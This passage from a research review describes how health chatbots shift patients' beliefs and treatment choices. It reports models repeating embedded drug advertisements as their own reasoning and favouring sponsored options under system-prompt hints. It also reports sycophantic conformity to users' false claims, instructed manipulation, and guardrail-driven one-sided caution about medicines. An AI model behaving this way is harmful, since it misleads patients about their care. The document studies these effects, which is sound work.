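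The visits themselves changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points (average 87%). Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points (average 18%) and for antibiotics by 1.5 points (average 13%). The share of visits with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points (average 23%). Spending on medicines fell slightly, and total costs did not measurably change.

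Most patients ignored the link, so the effect on those who used it must have been larger. Chen and colleagues estimate it with a method that amounts to dividing the effect of access by the share who used it:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ share who used it

For prescriptions this gives −4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about −27 percentage points, and for tests about +16. The method assumes that the link had no effect on people who never opened the chatbot, which seems reasonable. Still, 27 points is a surprisingly large effect given that four in five users sent the chatbot only one message. The estimates also apply only to people who chose to use it, who were younger than non-users and more often male and in formal jobs.

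Physicians wrote the prescriptions, so the chatbot's influence had to pass through them. Among users who answered a survey, 81% said they had told their physician about the chatbot. More of the chatbot's slant got past physicians who had said that medical knowledge patients pick up elsewhere is very helpful. In this group prescribing fell by about 10 points and testing rose by about 9, while among the other physicians prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed.

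The effect on testing may have lasted. Three to six months later, visits by patients who had been given access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this result is only marginally significant. The effect on prescribing had disappeared by then.

The evidence on satisfaction and intended compliance is weaker, because it comes from a survey that only 13% of patients answered. Of those with access to the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. After adjustment for patient and physician characteristics, the gap was 4.1 points and statistically significant. About 83% of patients with access and 86% of those without were very satisfied with the visit, a difference that could be due to chance. Hospital records show that patients with access bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests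 as often as those without. The chatbot may therefore have weakened patients' intention to comply, but there is no sign that it reduced compliance.

The researchers registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. But the public abstract of the registration, Chen's *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025), describes a study of service quality and does not mention slanted advice. The researchers may therefore have formed their interpretation after seeing the data, although this would not invalidate the randomised comparison.

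### Whether caution about medicines is harmful

The Sichuan experiment doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off, because nobody judged whether each missing prescription had been needed. Chinese hospitals have long overprescribed antibiotics, so a patient with a cold probably benefited from going home without them, but a patient with high blood pressure probably did not benefit from going home without tablets. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, but the difference is only marginally significant, and it could mean either that they recovered sooner or that they just felt less need to come back. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the net effect was good.

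Even so, the experiment helps compare persuasion with jailbreaks. The invented example in which slanted answers did more harm than jailbreaks assumed that slanted answers cause one bad choice per 1,000 people. By the researchers' estimate, about 270 fewer of every 1,000 visits ended with a prescription when the patient had used the chatbot. If at least one of those 270 patients needed the medicine, the assumption holds for people about to see a physician. The example also assumed that each bad choice costs half a year of healthy life, which is probably too much for a typical outpatient prescription. The comparison should also subtract the benefit to patients who avoided a useless antibiotic.

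Whether the process was fair is a separate question. Side effects are relevant to a decision about a drug, so an accurate warning about them is rational persuasion. The chatbot said little about the drawbacks of tests, which is harder to defend because tests can raise false alarms, lead to unnecessary procedures and cost money. A patient who hears the drawbacks of drugs but not of tests gets a lopsided comparison, even if every statement is true. In about a quarter of its mentions of other medicines, the chatbot gave a caution but no recommendation, much like the answer that put the woman off her statin.

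Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to the guardrails that developers build into their models. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims of model behaviour. A developer risks a lawsuit if its model recommends a drug that injures someone, but the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. To check whether other models had the same slant, the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. These models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, compared with 10% to 56% for medicines. The researchers argue that the models would not differ so much if their caution simply followed the medical evidence.

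The liability argument explains the differences between models better than what they share. All the models expressed more caution about medicines than about tests, and they could have learned this from medical writing, which lists many side effects for every drug but says much less about the risks of a blood test. Some of the differences also come from how the responses were labelled. For example, GPT-4o often wrote that the doctor may prescribe something, and this was labelled as a recommendation without caution. Liability is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not vary it.

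Whatever the cause, the guardrails pushed patients in one direction regardless of what each patient needed. That push may well do more good than harm in a hospital that prescribes something at 87% of visits, but it could do more harm among patients who already tend to skip their pills. The experiment supports the first premise whether the caution helped or hurt, because no attacker was involved and the model broke no rule.

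### Slants nobody asked for

Guardrails are deliberate, but a model can also acquire a slant from its training data without anyone choosing it. The clearest experiment, described in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), comes from outside health. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read about two events in American history, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read GPT-4o's default summaries and others read the Wikipedia entries. Readers of the default summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events, even though the information was accurate and nobody had told the model to persuade anyone.

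The difference was slight, roughly that between a moderate stance and a somewhat liberal one. Karell thinks such effects could build up in people who consult chatbots often, but the experiment did not test this. Comparing two texts also can't show which of them is slanted. The experiment did find that people can be influenced without asking for advice. This matters for health because even a patient who only wants to know what a treatment involves reads an answer in which someone has chosen what to emphasize.

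In drug recommendations, the unplanned slant seems to favour well-known brands. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports a study in *Nature Health* by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University and colleagues. Five leading models overwhelmingly recommended particular products over others with the same active ingredient, and their choices were linked to brand recognition and online visibility. These choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and raised costs substantially in a simulation. Two products with the same ingredient should usually work equally well, so the harm to patients is mainly financial, unless the price makes them go without the drug.

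Patients may also see more brand names than clinicians do. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, found that answers mentioning the antidepressant sertraline included its brand name, Zoloft, 35% of the time when the question came from a patient and 17% when it came from a clinician. For the antipsychotic aripiprazole, sold as Abilify, the figures were 37% and 13%. This is weak evidence of commercial slant, because a patient may know the name Zoloft but not sertraline, and using the familiar name would make the answer clearer.

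False claims can enter the same way. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of older models, found that models seemed more likely to repeat an unsupported medical claim when a larger share of the training documents discussing the claim agreed with it. A supplement seller might therefore influence a future model by filling the web with articles, without contacting the model's developer, although the study did not test whether anyone has done this.

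### Instructions and advertisements

An operator can slant advice on purpose, as the consent text that left out bleeding showed, but can also improve it by the same means. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on questions about quitting smoking and found that an added prompt made four of them mention prescription medicines more often, while the other two already mentioned them frequently. When asked about quitting with gummies, an unapproved method, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered an average of 4.2 of seven key facts without the prompt and 5.7 with it. A company that sells the gummies could presumably write a prompt with the opposite effect.

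The best tests of commercial instructions come from outside health. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how 23 models act when the company's advertising revenue conflicts with the user's interest. When the system prompt contained a mild hint about sponsorship, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Just Ask for a Table*. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1% and zero, respectively.

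The models could compare the flights fairly but often didn't unless asked, and a patient who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. A table also helps less with drugs than with flights, because anyone can see which fare is lower, but a drug table can leave out an important interaction.

It is not clear that any company is steering patients in this way. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health chatbots, and neither demonstrated systematic steering. Outside medicine, the review found several clear cases, including models that favored certain providers' services when writing code. Too few studies have examined health chatbots for the lack of evidence to be reassuring.

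The drug-advertising study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, shows how promotional text can affect a model that reads it. The French-language article *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026) describes how researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai sent more than 258,000 queries to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, each model chose one of four drugs for a patient. Some queries included an advertisement, labelled as paid, before the case. The advertisement described a drug but did not ask the model to recommend it.

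The overall rise was from 35% to 47.6%, but the effect differed widely between companies' models. The three Gemini models chose the advertised drug over 20 percentage points more often, and OpenAI's models chose it 3 to 18 points more often. The three most advanced Claude models showed no net effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

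The advertisement shifted the models' choice among acceptable drugs but didn't lead them to recommend an unproven supplement or an unsuitable treatment. This limits the medical harm, but it also makes the influence hard to spot, because a doctor who checked the answer against the guidelines would find nothing wrong. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 30% of answers, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they explained their choice in their own words, they repeated 53% of the advertisement's arguments if they had picked the advertised drug, compared with 19% if they hadn't. A patient would read those arguments as the chatbot's own reasoning.

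These results probably overstate how much advertising affects patients today, because the researchers put the advertisement directly into the query. OpenAI says that advertisements in ChatGPT are separate from the answers and cannot appear near health topics, according to IQVIA's *ai advertising is coming to healthcare* (2026). Google's AI Mode does show advertisements beside health questions, but Adthena's *Pharma in Google AI Mode* found none from a leading prescription brand among 50,000 placements, though it did find some from over-the-counter brands such as Vicks. How long companies hold back will depend partly on advertising rules.

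Promotional text can also reach a model through a web search, usually without an "advertisement" label. This may be why chatbots sent users to private clinics' information in the Simon Fraser University study of stem cell questions.

### When the patient supplies the slant

Sometimes the slant comes from the patient's question. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, every model denied that vaccines contain microchips when asked whether there was any evidence for it. But when asked *how* vaccines contain microchips, two early models, Alpaca and Flan T5, gave technical-sounding explanations.

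*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *When helpfulness backfires*, three older OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family complied with all 50 illogical requests for false information about medicines. The models could match the drugs' brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to recognize the mistake.

Patients more often arrive with a theory about what is wrong with them than deliberately ask for false information. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 cases from a set of US medical licensing exam questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed a plausible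 wrong answer, stressed the details that supported it and played down the rest without leaving them out. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose a final answer.

All six models did worse with the biased patient. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 72.8% to 65.8%. Smaller models fell much further, and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 64% to 25%, the score it would get by guessing. Today's leading models would probably lose less, because these six date from 2024 or earlier and the larger ones had smaller drops.

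Zuo and colleagues also report that over a third of the errors with biased patients matched the patient's wrong belief, which they take as a sign of systematic conformity. That figure alone is weak evidence because random errors among three wrong answers would match the patient's belief a third of the time, and the researchers had picked the most tempting wrong answer as the belief. The drop in accuracy is more convincing because the cases were the same in both versions.

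The models seem to have failed even though their conversations with biased patients often contained the facts needed for a better diagnosis. When the researchers gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, its final answers were 10 to 39 points more accurate than theirs for most of the models tested. Prompts that warned the original models about biased patients helped little and inconsistently.

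Sycophancy is much rarer when the user merely contradicts the model. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, put 500 medical questions to five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials, each with a physician-checked false claim. When the claim came with the first question, the models endorsed it in 2.5% of trials. When the user raised it after a correct answer, the models abandoned that answer in 7% of trials. That rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a model based on DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also graded every answer, including its own, but its grades closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 480.

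After answering correctly, models gave in to a challenge in 5% of trials when the user claimed to be a layperson and in 9% when the user claimed to be a physician. Made-up sources made the models more sycophantic when cited in a first question, but less so when cited in a later challenge. A possible explanation is that, in their written reasoning, the models examined the fake evidence more closely when they already had an answer to defend. Putting the verified answer in the system prompt reduced the rate at which models gave in to a challenge only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

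The gap between the two studies is partly due to the models and the difficulty of the questions, but the patient's role probably matters too. Users in the second study disputed a fact that the model could recall, whereas patients in the first controlled the description of their own symptoms, and the chatbot had no other source for it. A man who is sure his chest pain is indigestion may describe it as burning and mention last night's curry before the ache in his arm.

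## How far AI conversations move health beliefs and choices

A slanted answer can only harm patients if it changes what they believe or do. The Sichuan hospital experiment found changes in real treatment, but its chatbot had not been told to persuade anyone, and a physician made the final decision on every prescription. In experiments on deliberate persuasion, which are a more direct test, conversations have changed people's minds about their health, often within minutes. But written text sometimes works just as well, and few experiments have followed people long enough to see what they did afterward.

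### A choice between two invented supplements

In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 3,189 of the participants did the health task, believing they were testing a new AI health platform. Each chose a topic (sleep, gut health or inflammation) and read short descriptions of two supplements the researchers had made up. In each pair, one supplement worked better but carried more risk. For example, the stronger sleep tablet was described as putting 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes but leaving 30% groggy for two or three hours the next morning. The gentler one took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. Participants then rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

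The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions, each presenting a one-sided case for one of the supplements. In two of them, the person chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to manipulate the person in one condition and to promote the supplement without deception in the other. In the third, the person turned over six cards with short reviews, supposedly from a focus group, including one headed "Out cold in 15 minutes!" Three of the reviews praised the promoted supplement and three criticised its rival.

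Afterwards everyone marked their preference again, and the researchers counted changes differently depending on where each person had started. People who already leaned towards the promoted supplement, or had no preference, counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it, for example from 60 to 80. People who had leaned the other way counted as *flipped* if they crossed the midpoint. The measure is crude, because someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as flipped but someone who moved from 10 to 49 didn't.

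Participants then decided whether to give up some or all of their bonus pay for a trial of the supplement they had chosen, and whether to ask to consult a health adviser about it. A fifth of the bonus bought a three-day trial, and the whole bonus bought a seven-day trial.

The table shows the share of people who did each thing. For the chatbots, it also shows the odds ratio compared with the cards, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

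| Outcome | Review cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened preference | 57.7% | 50.0%; 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 58.7%; 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Flipped preference | 46.3% | 40.7%; 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 55.1%; 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9%; 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 11.0%; 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Asked for a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1%; 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 21.4%; 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |

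Only two of the eight comparisons show a clear difference from the cards. The chatbot told to manipulate flipped the preferences of about 9 percentage points more people than the cards did. The chatbot told not to deceive strengthened the preferences of about 8 percentage points fewer people, a result that is barely significant after correction for multiple tests. Counting both kinds of change, 57% of the people who talked to the first chatbot moved toward the promoted supplement, compared with 46% of those who talked to the second and 52% of those who read the cards.

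Neither chatbot measurably changed what people did with their money. But the interval for the chatbot told to manipulate is wide, ranging from a slight fall in the share of people who paid for a trial to a rise from about 10% to 14%.

### Why the cards did so well

Half of the people who could strengthen their preference for the supplement the chatbot was promoting did so after talking to it. The odds ratio of 0.73 means that the cards did better and isn't a sign that the chatbot put people off the supplement. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show how far any of the three conditions moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

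The choice of comparison also affects the study's conclusion that AI manipulation worked worst in health and best in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds. Compared with the cards, the chatbot told to manipulate had an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthening a preference in finance and 1.04 in health. But it strengthened the preferences of a smaller share of people in finance (49%) than in health (59%). The finance odds ratio was so high because the finance cards strengthened the preferences of only 17% of their readers. The chatbot did flip a larger share of preferences in finance (65%) than in health (55%), although the health cards were again more persuasive than the finance cards.

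Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the format of the cards may explain this. The health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users, while the finance cards summarised analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results. A stranger's account of waking up with a clear head may be more convincing than an analyst's view.

Their other explanation is that Gemini's built-in guardrails on health may have kept the chatbot close to the information in its instructions and made the conversation dull. The participants' ratings fit this. On a five-point scale for how knowledgeable the chatbot was, people gave the one told not to deceive 2.8 in the health task, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy, and they found it more repetitive in health. The chatbot told to manipulate got somewhat better ratings in health and changed more minds. But people may rate a chatbot poorly because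 it failed to convince them, so the ratings can't establish that dullness was the cause.

The use of invented products may also have limited the chatbot's persuasiveness. A model that must not make anything up can add little to a three-line description of a tablet that doesn't exist. It can give far more detail about public broadcasting or the risks of technology shares, and could do the same for a statin. Factual detail appears to account for much of AI's persuasiveness in other fields, so the health task may understate how persuasive a chatbot could be about a real drug.

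The study can't separate these explanations because the subject, the guardrails and the style of the cards changed together from one task to the next. To tell them apart, a new study would have to put analyst-style text on the health cards, run the same conversations with a model that had no health guardrails, and add a group that got no information.

### Whether manipulation made the difference

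The chatbot told to manipulate flipped more people than the one told not to deceive, but it is unclear whether manipulative tactics caused the difference. Akbulut and colleagues counted those tactics only in the public policy conversations, because they had checked their automated judge, another language model, only on that kind of text. In those conversations, 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency, compared with 8.8% of replies from the chatbot told not to deceive.

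Nobody knows the corresponding figures for health. The chatbot may have produced the 55% by frightening people about side effects, or just by being more engaging to talk to.

The policy conversations give another reason to doubt that the crudest tactics do the most damage. The more a conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, the less likely the person was to adopt the model's view, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change. These correlations are weak, and the causation may run the other way, since a model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

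The results also differed between countries. In the health task, Indian participants strengthened their preference less often than British and American participants, but they were more likely to pay for a trial and to ask for an adviser. Smaller changes in stated belief evidently do not rule out more action, so belief scores from one country are a poor guide to behaviour in another.

### Chatbots compared with official leaflets

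A trial led by the University of Pennsylvania included the group that the supplement study lacked. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children had not had, or might not have had, the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. They reported the trial in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, and *JAMA Network Open* published it in 2026 as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. At the start, the parents put their likelihood of vaccinating their child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average.

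About a week later, one group of parents spent at least three minutes reading 600 to 700 words of their own government's material on the vaccine, while another got no message. The other two groups spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and information about each parent's main reason for hesitating. One version wrote in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other kept to three conversational sentences at a time.

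Compared with no message, all three interventions initially raised parents' intention to vaccinate, the leaflet by 0.53 standard deviations, the default chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational chatbot by 0.33. The default chatbot's effect is roughly 12 points on the 100-point scale, which is large for a few minutes' conversation with hesitant parents. Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for each parent's starting point, which removes much of the ordinary spread between people and makes the standardised figures look larger than unadjusted ones.

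The chatbots' effects then faded. After 15 days, parents who had used the conversational chatbot or read the leaflet were still keener on vaccination than parents who got no message, but those who had used the default chatbot were not. After 45 days, only the leaflet had a measurable effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. None of the three groups reported more vaccinations than the group that got no message, and American parents in the three groups were no more likely to click on a link to book one.

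The comparison was somewhat uneven, mostly in the chatbots' favour. Parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the leaflet and rated it as more empathetic. More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 72 opened the survey but never gave a final answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. The parents who left had been slightly more hesitant on average. If the chatbots lost mainly parents they were failing to convince, the true effect was smaller than reported.

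The leaflet may have worked well because parents responded mainly to the amount of relevant information, which a good leaflet also supplies. The default chatbot, which wrote about 820 words per conversation, had a larger immediate effect than the conversational one, which wrote about 370. But the researchers didn't vary length separately from style, so this explanation remains a guess.

"Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," said Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior researcher, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). He is right when a health agency is deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but for judging harm, the comparison with nothing is more informative than he allows. A chatbot that argues against a vaccine can do damage even if it is only about as persuasive as a leaflet, as long as it reaches a parent who hasn't read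 the leaflet.

Another American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, had a more favourable result for chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues report that text conversations with the older model GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a government brochure did. But parents spent much more time with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they reported their intentions in the same session. An advantage measured within minutes may not last, as the default chatbot's effect in the Penn trial shows.

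None of these trials tested whether a chatbot could talk parents out of vaccinating, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow one that did. So the evidence on real health decisions comes almost entirely from chatbots arguing for the medically recommended choice, and we don't know whether they would be equally good at arguing against it. Outside health, Costello and colleagues found that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories, so there is no reason to assume that chatbots can persuade people only of what is true.

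### Behaviour without a change of mind

The best evidence that a chatbot can increase vaccination comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. They randomly selected half the classes and gave parents in those classes two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot, which took its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. Parents in the other classes got only the usual local vaccine promotion.

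After two weeks, 7.1% of the parents with access had booked a vaccination for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the others. Of the parents with access, 49.1% had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others.

Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. This was so even though the researchers counted every parent who had booked as willing. The Penn trial found the opposite pattern, with a change in intention but none in reported vaccinations.

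The most likely explanation is that the two groups of parents differed from the start. Nearly three quarters of those in China were already willing to vaccinate, so the chatbot had little hesitancy to overcome. They probably lacked a reason to act that week and an idea of how to go about it. They often asked the chatbot about eligibility, prices and appointments, and they had to pay for the vaccine themselves. The Penn parents had mostly decided against the vaccine or were putting it off. Conversation length can't explain the difference, because a typical session in China lasted 2.9 minutes.

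The result may slightly overstate the chatbot's effect. Hou and colleagues sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days, and accept that these reminders may have raised interest on their own. Most of the difference between the groups consists of self-reported bookings, and a booking may not lead to a vaccination. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other.

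Even so, the gap of 5.3 percentage points is more than fifty times the change of 1 in 1,000 assumed for slanted answers in the formula for comparing harms, though here the gap counts as a benefit. It also suggests that studies which measure only attitudes can miss influence completely, since a survey of willingness would have found no effect from the Chinese chatbot.

A supplement seller's chatbot could do harm by getting people who already rather like supplements to order one today, even if it converted no sceptics.

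### Students who asked about flu myths

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot a goal or a purpose-built set of facts. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, where nobody told the chatbot to persuade the participants. They asked undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest to use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about flu vaccination, including common myths.

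The students' misconceptions fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes towards flu vaccination rose from 5.84 to 6.18. In all 149 conversations about flu, ChatGPT gave explanations that countered misconceptions. In 59% of them, it encouraged the student to check the information, for instance with a healthcare provider, and in 44% it mentioned agreement among experts.

The direction is encouraging, but the design is weak because Lu and colleagues measured the same students before and after they talked with ChatGPT and had no control group. People who answer the same questions twice within a short time may remember their first answers, think harder the second time or guess what the researchers hope to find. The students also discussed climate change with ChatGPT, and their misconceptions about it did not change, which suggests that answering twice doesn't by itself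 lower the score. But those misconceptions started low, so they had less room to fall.

The reported effect size of 0.56 isn't directly comparable with the Penn trial's 0.48 because it divides the average change by how much the changes varied between students. Dividing by the ordinary spread of the students' answers instead gives about 0.42. The participants were students on communication courses who took part for extra credit. They already favoured the vaccine and were unlike the patients for whom flu is most dangerous. The study shows that ordinary ChatGPT answers can accompany better beliefs about a vaccine, but not how much of the improvement ChatGPT caused.

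### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

Language models and people were about equally persuasive, on average, in seven studies that compared them directly. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled these studies, which included 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

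The average combines studies that differ widely, and it is hardly informative about health. Four of the 12 comparisons concern health, and all four tested single messages written by GPT-3 or GPT-4, not the conversations in which patients actually use these models. In two of the four, participants only rated how effective a pro-vaccination message seemed.

Hölbling and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for the subject, the language model and the format together. In this model, conversations are associated with more persuasion than single messages, and health with more than politics. The model estimates that GPT-4 has an advantage of 0.44 over a human in interactive conversations about health. No study in the analysis combined those features, so the estimate comes from adding up patterns in other studies. The researchers warn that with five factors and 12 data points,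 such patterns can easily arise by chance.

Their search ended in May 2025, and all the models they covered are now old. Newer ones may well persuade better. But even a chatbot that was only as persuasive as a human would matter, because it can reach far more people.

### From paid volunteers to patients

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon accepts that AI can change minds but doubts that this will matter as much as many people fear. He notes that the best evidence comes from paid participants. In probably the largest such study, with more than 42,000 people in the UK, conversations about politics moved attitudes by around 10 points out of 100. Simon argues that outside the laboratory, getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and shifting a view the person already holds is harder still.

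Political campaign costs support his point about attention. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. AI-generated text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 must go on reaching people.

Attention is a much smaller problem in health, because patients start the conversation. Settled views may be an obstacle for someone who has refused vaccines for ten years, but probably not for someone who noticed a lump yesterday. By this reasoning, the supplement task should have been easy for the chatbots, since nobody can have a settled view about a product that doesn't exist. But they did no better than cards on most measures, which is some evidence against the idea that people can't resist persuasion by AI.

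Paid experiments can also exaggerate effects by requiring attention. The Penn parents had to stay for at least three minutes, and the supplement participants had to complete at least five exchanges. Some people may give the answer they think the researchers want. Sehgal and colleagues tried to reduce this by leaving a week between the first survey and the conversation, but most experiments take place in one sitting.

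Other features have the opposite effect. A paid participant gets one conversation with a chatbot that someone else chose, about a subject that may not matter much to them. A patient may return to a familiar chatbot for months, with more at stake and more reason to read closely. In the Chinese trial, parents who used the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to book or get a vaccination as those who used it once or twice. But the trial didn't randomise how often parents used it, so the more frequent users may already have been keener on vaccination.

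The gap between intention and behaviour probably depends on what the chatbot recommends. To vaccinate a child, a parent has to find a clinic, book a time, perhaps pay, and turn up. Sehgal and colleagues point to a trial on bowel cancer screening in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test but no more willing to have a colonoscopy, which demands much more of them.

Most of the experiments that measured real behaviour asked people to take an action, but harmful health advice often encourages inaction, such as not taking a statin, skipping a follow-up appointment or waiting to see whether chest pain passes. Patients can follow such advice just by staying at home. The Penn trial's finding of no effect on vaccination is therefore weak reassurance about a chatbot that discourages treatment. In the Sichuan hospital, a chatbot that mostly cautioned against medicines reduced prescriptions.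 No trial has yet compared how easily the same chatbot talks people into a treatment and out of it.

The effects that matter most for the whole population may also be too small for any of these experiments to detect. Suppose 10% of patients normally skip a drug they need, and slanted answers raise that share by 1 in 1,000, to 10.1%. A trial would need about 1.4 million patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the rise. The supplement study had about 1,050. A finding of "no measurable effect on behaviour" in a study that size rules out a drastic decline in people's judgement, but it is compatible with far more harm than in this example. Only a chatbot company, or a health service that can link chatbot access with medical records as the Sichuan hospital did, could run a trial large enough to detect such a small effect.

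## What tailoring adds to an argument

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can make a different case to each person, and many fears about AI persuasion concern this ability. So far there is only weak evidence for a central fear, that a model could use personal data to find the argument someone is least able to resist. There is better evidence that chatbots persuade by giving relevant answers to whatever the person has just said.

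### One worry, three messages

In health promotion, tailoring has a fairly strict meaning. One standard definition, quoted in *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions*, is information "intended to reach one specific person", based on an assessment of that person. Studies of AI use "tailoring", "personalisation" and "microtargeting" more loosely, for at least three different things.

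Suppose a 68-year-old woman hasn't had a flu jab this autumn because, she says, last year's gave her flu. A chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination could tailor its reply to her demographic group, her personality or the reason she gave.

*Group tailoring* uses facts such as age, sex, education or political party. The chatbot might write, "Flu puts far more people over 65 in hospital than younger adults, and many countries offer your age group a stronger vaccine."

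*Personality tailoring* fits the message to a psychological trait. If a questionnaire or her earlier messages suggest that she is careful and likes to plan, the AI might reply, "You're the sort of person who gets the boiler serviced before winter. This is the same kind of precaution, and it takes ten minutes."

*Reason-based tailoring* uses what she has just said: "The injected vaccine contains no live virus, so it can't give you flu. It can cause a day or two of aches and fever. It also takes about two weeks to work, so you may have caught flu before it could protect you. How soon after the jab did you fall ill?"

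Only the reason-based reply deals with her worry. The remark about the boiler contains no information about the vaccine. The reply about her age does, because older people are in more danger from flu. Health differs here from most political campaigning. A campaign may learn from a voter's age which argument she will like, but a patient's age, pregnancy or other medicines change which facts apply to her. Some group tailoring in health is therefore good medicine. By contrast, the sentence that Scott Winters says he got from ChatGPT, about God not designing his body to fail, suited him as a former pastor but gave him no medical reasons.

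### Letters and leaflets before chatbots

Health researchers were testing tailored messages long before chatbots existed. Typically, people filled in a questionnaire and a computer used their answers to put together a letter or booklet. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of such printed materials, with 58,454 participants, and found an average correlation of r = 0.074 between tailoring and change in health behaviour. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to a standardised effect size like this:

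d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

This gives a *d* of about 0.15, so roughly 56% of people who got tailored material would do better than the average person in the comparison group.

More recent trials on exercise found much the same. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023) pooled 18 trials in people with or at risk of a long-term condition. Computer-tailored messages increased physical activity by 0.16 standard deviations compared with general health information, and by 0.29 compared with no messages. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, but they suggest that general information has nearly half the effect of a tailored message. Half of the trials had a moderate to high risk of bias, so even 0.16 may be too high.

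These effects are small, but they reflect what people did, often over many months, whereas most AI studies measure only what people say right after reading something.

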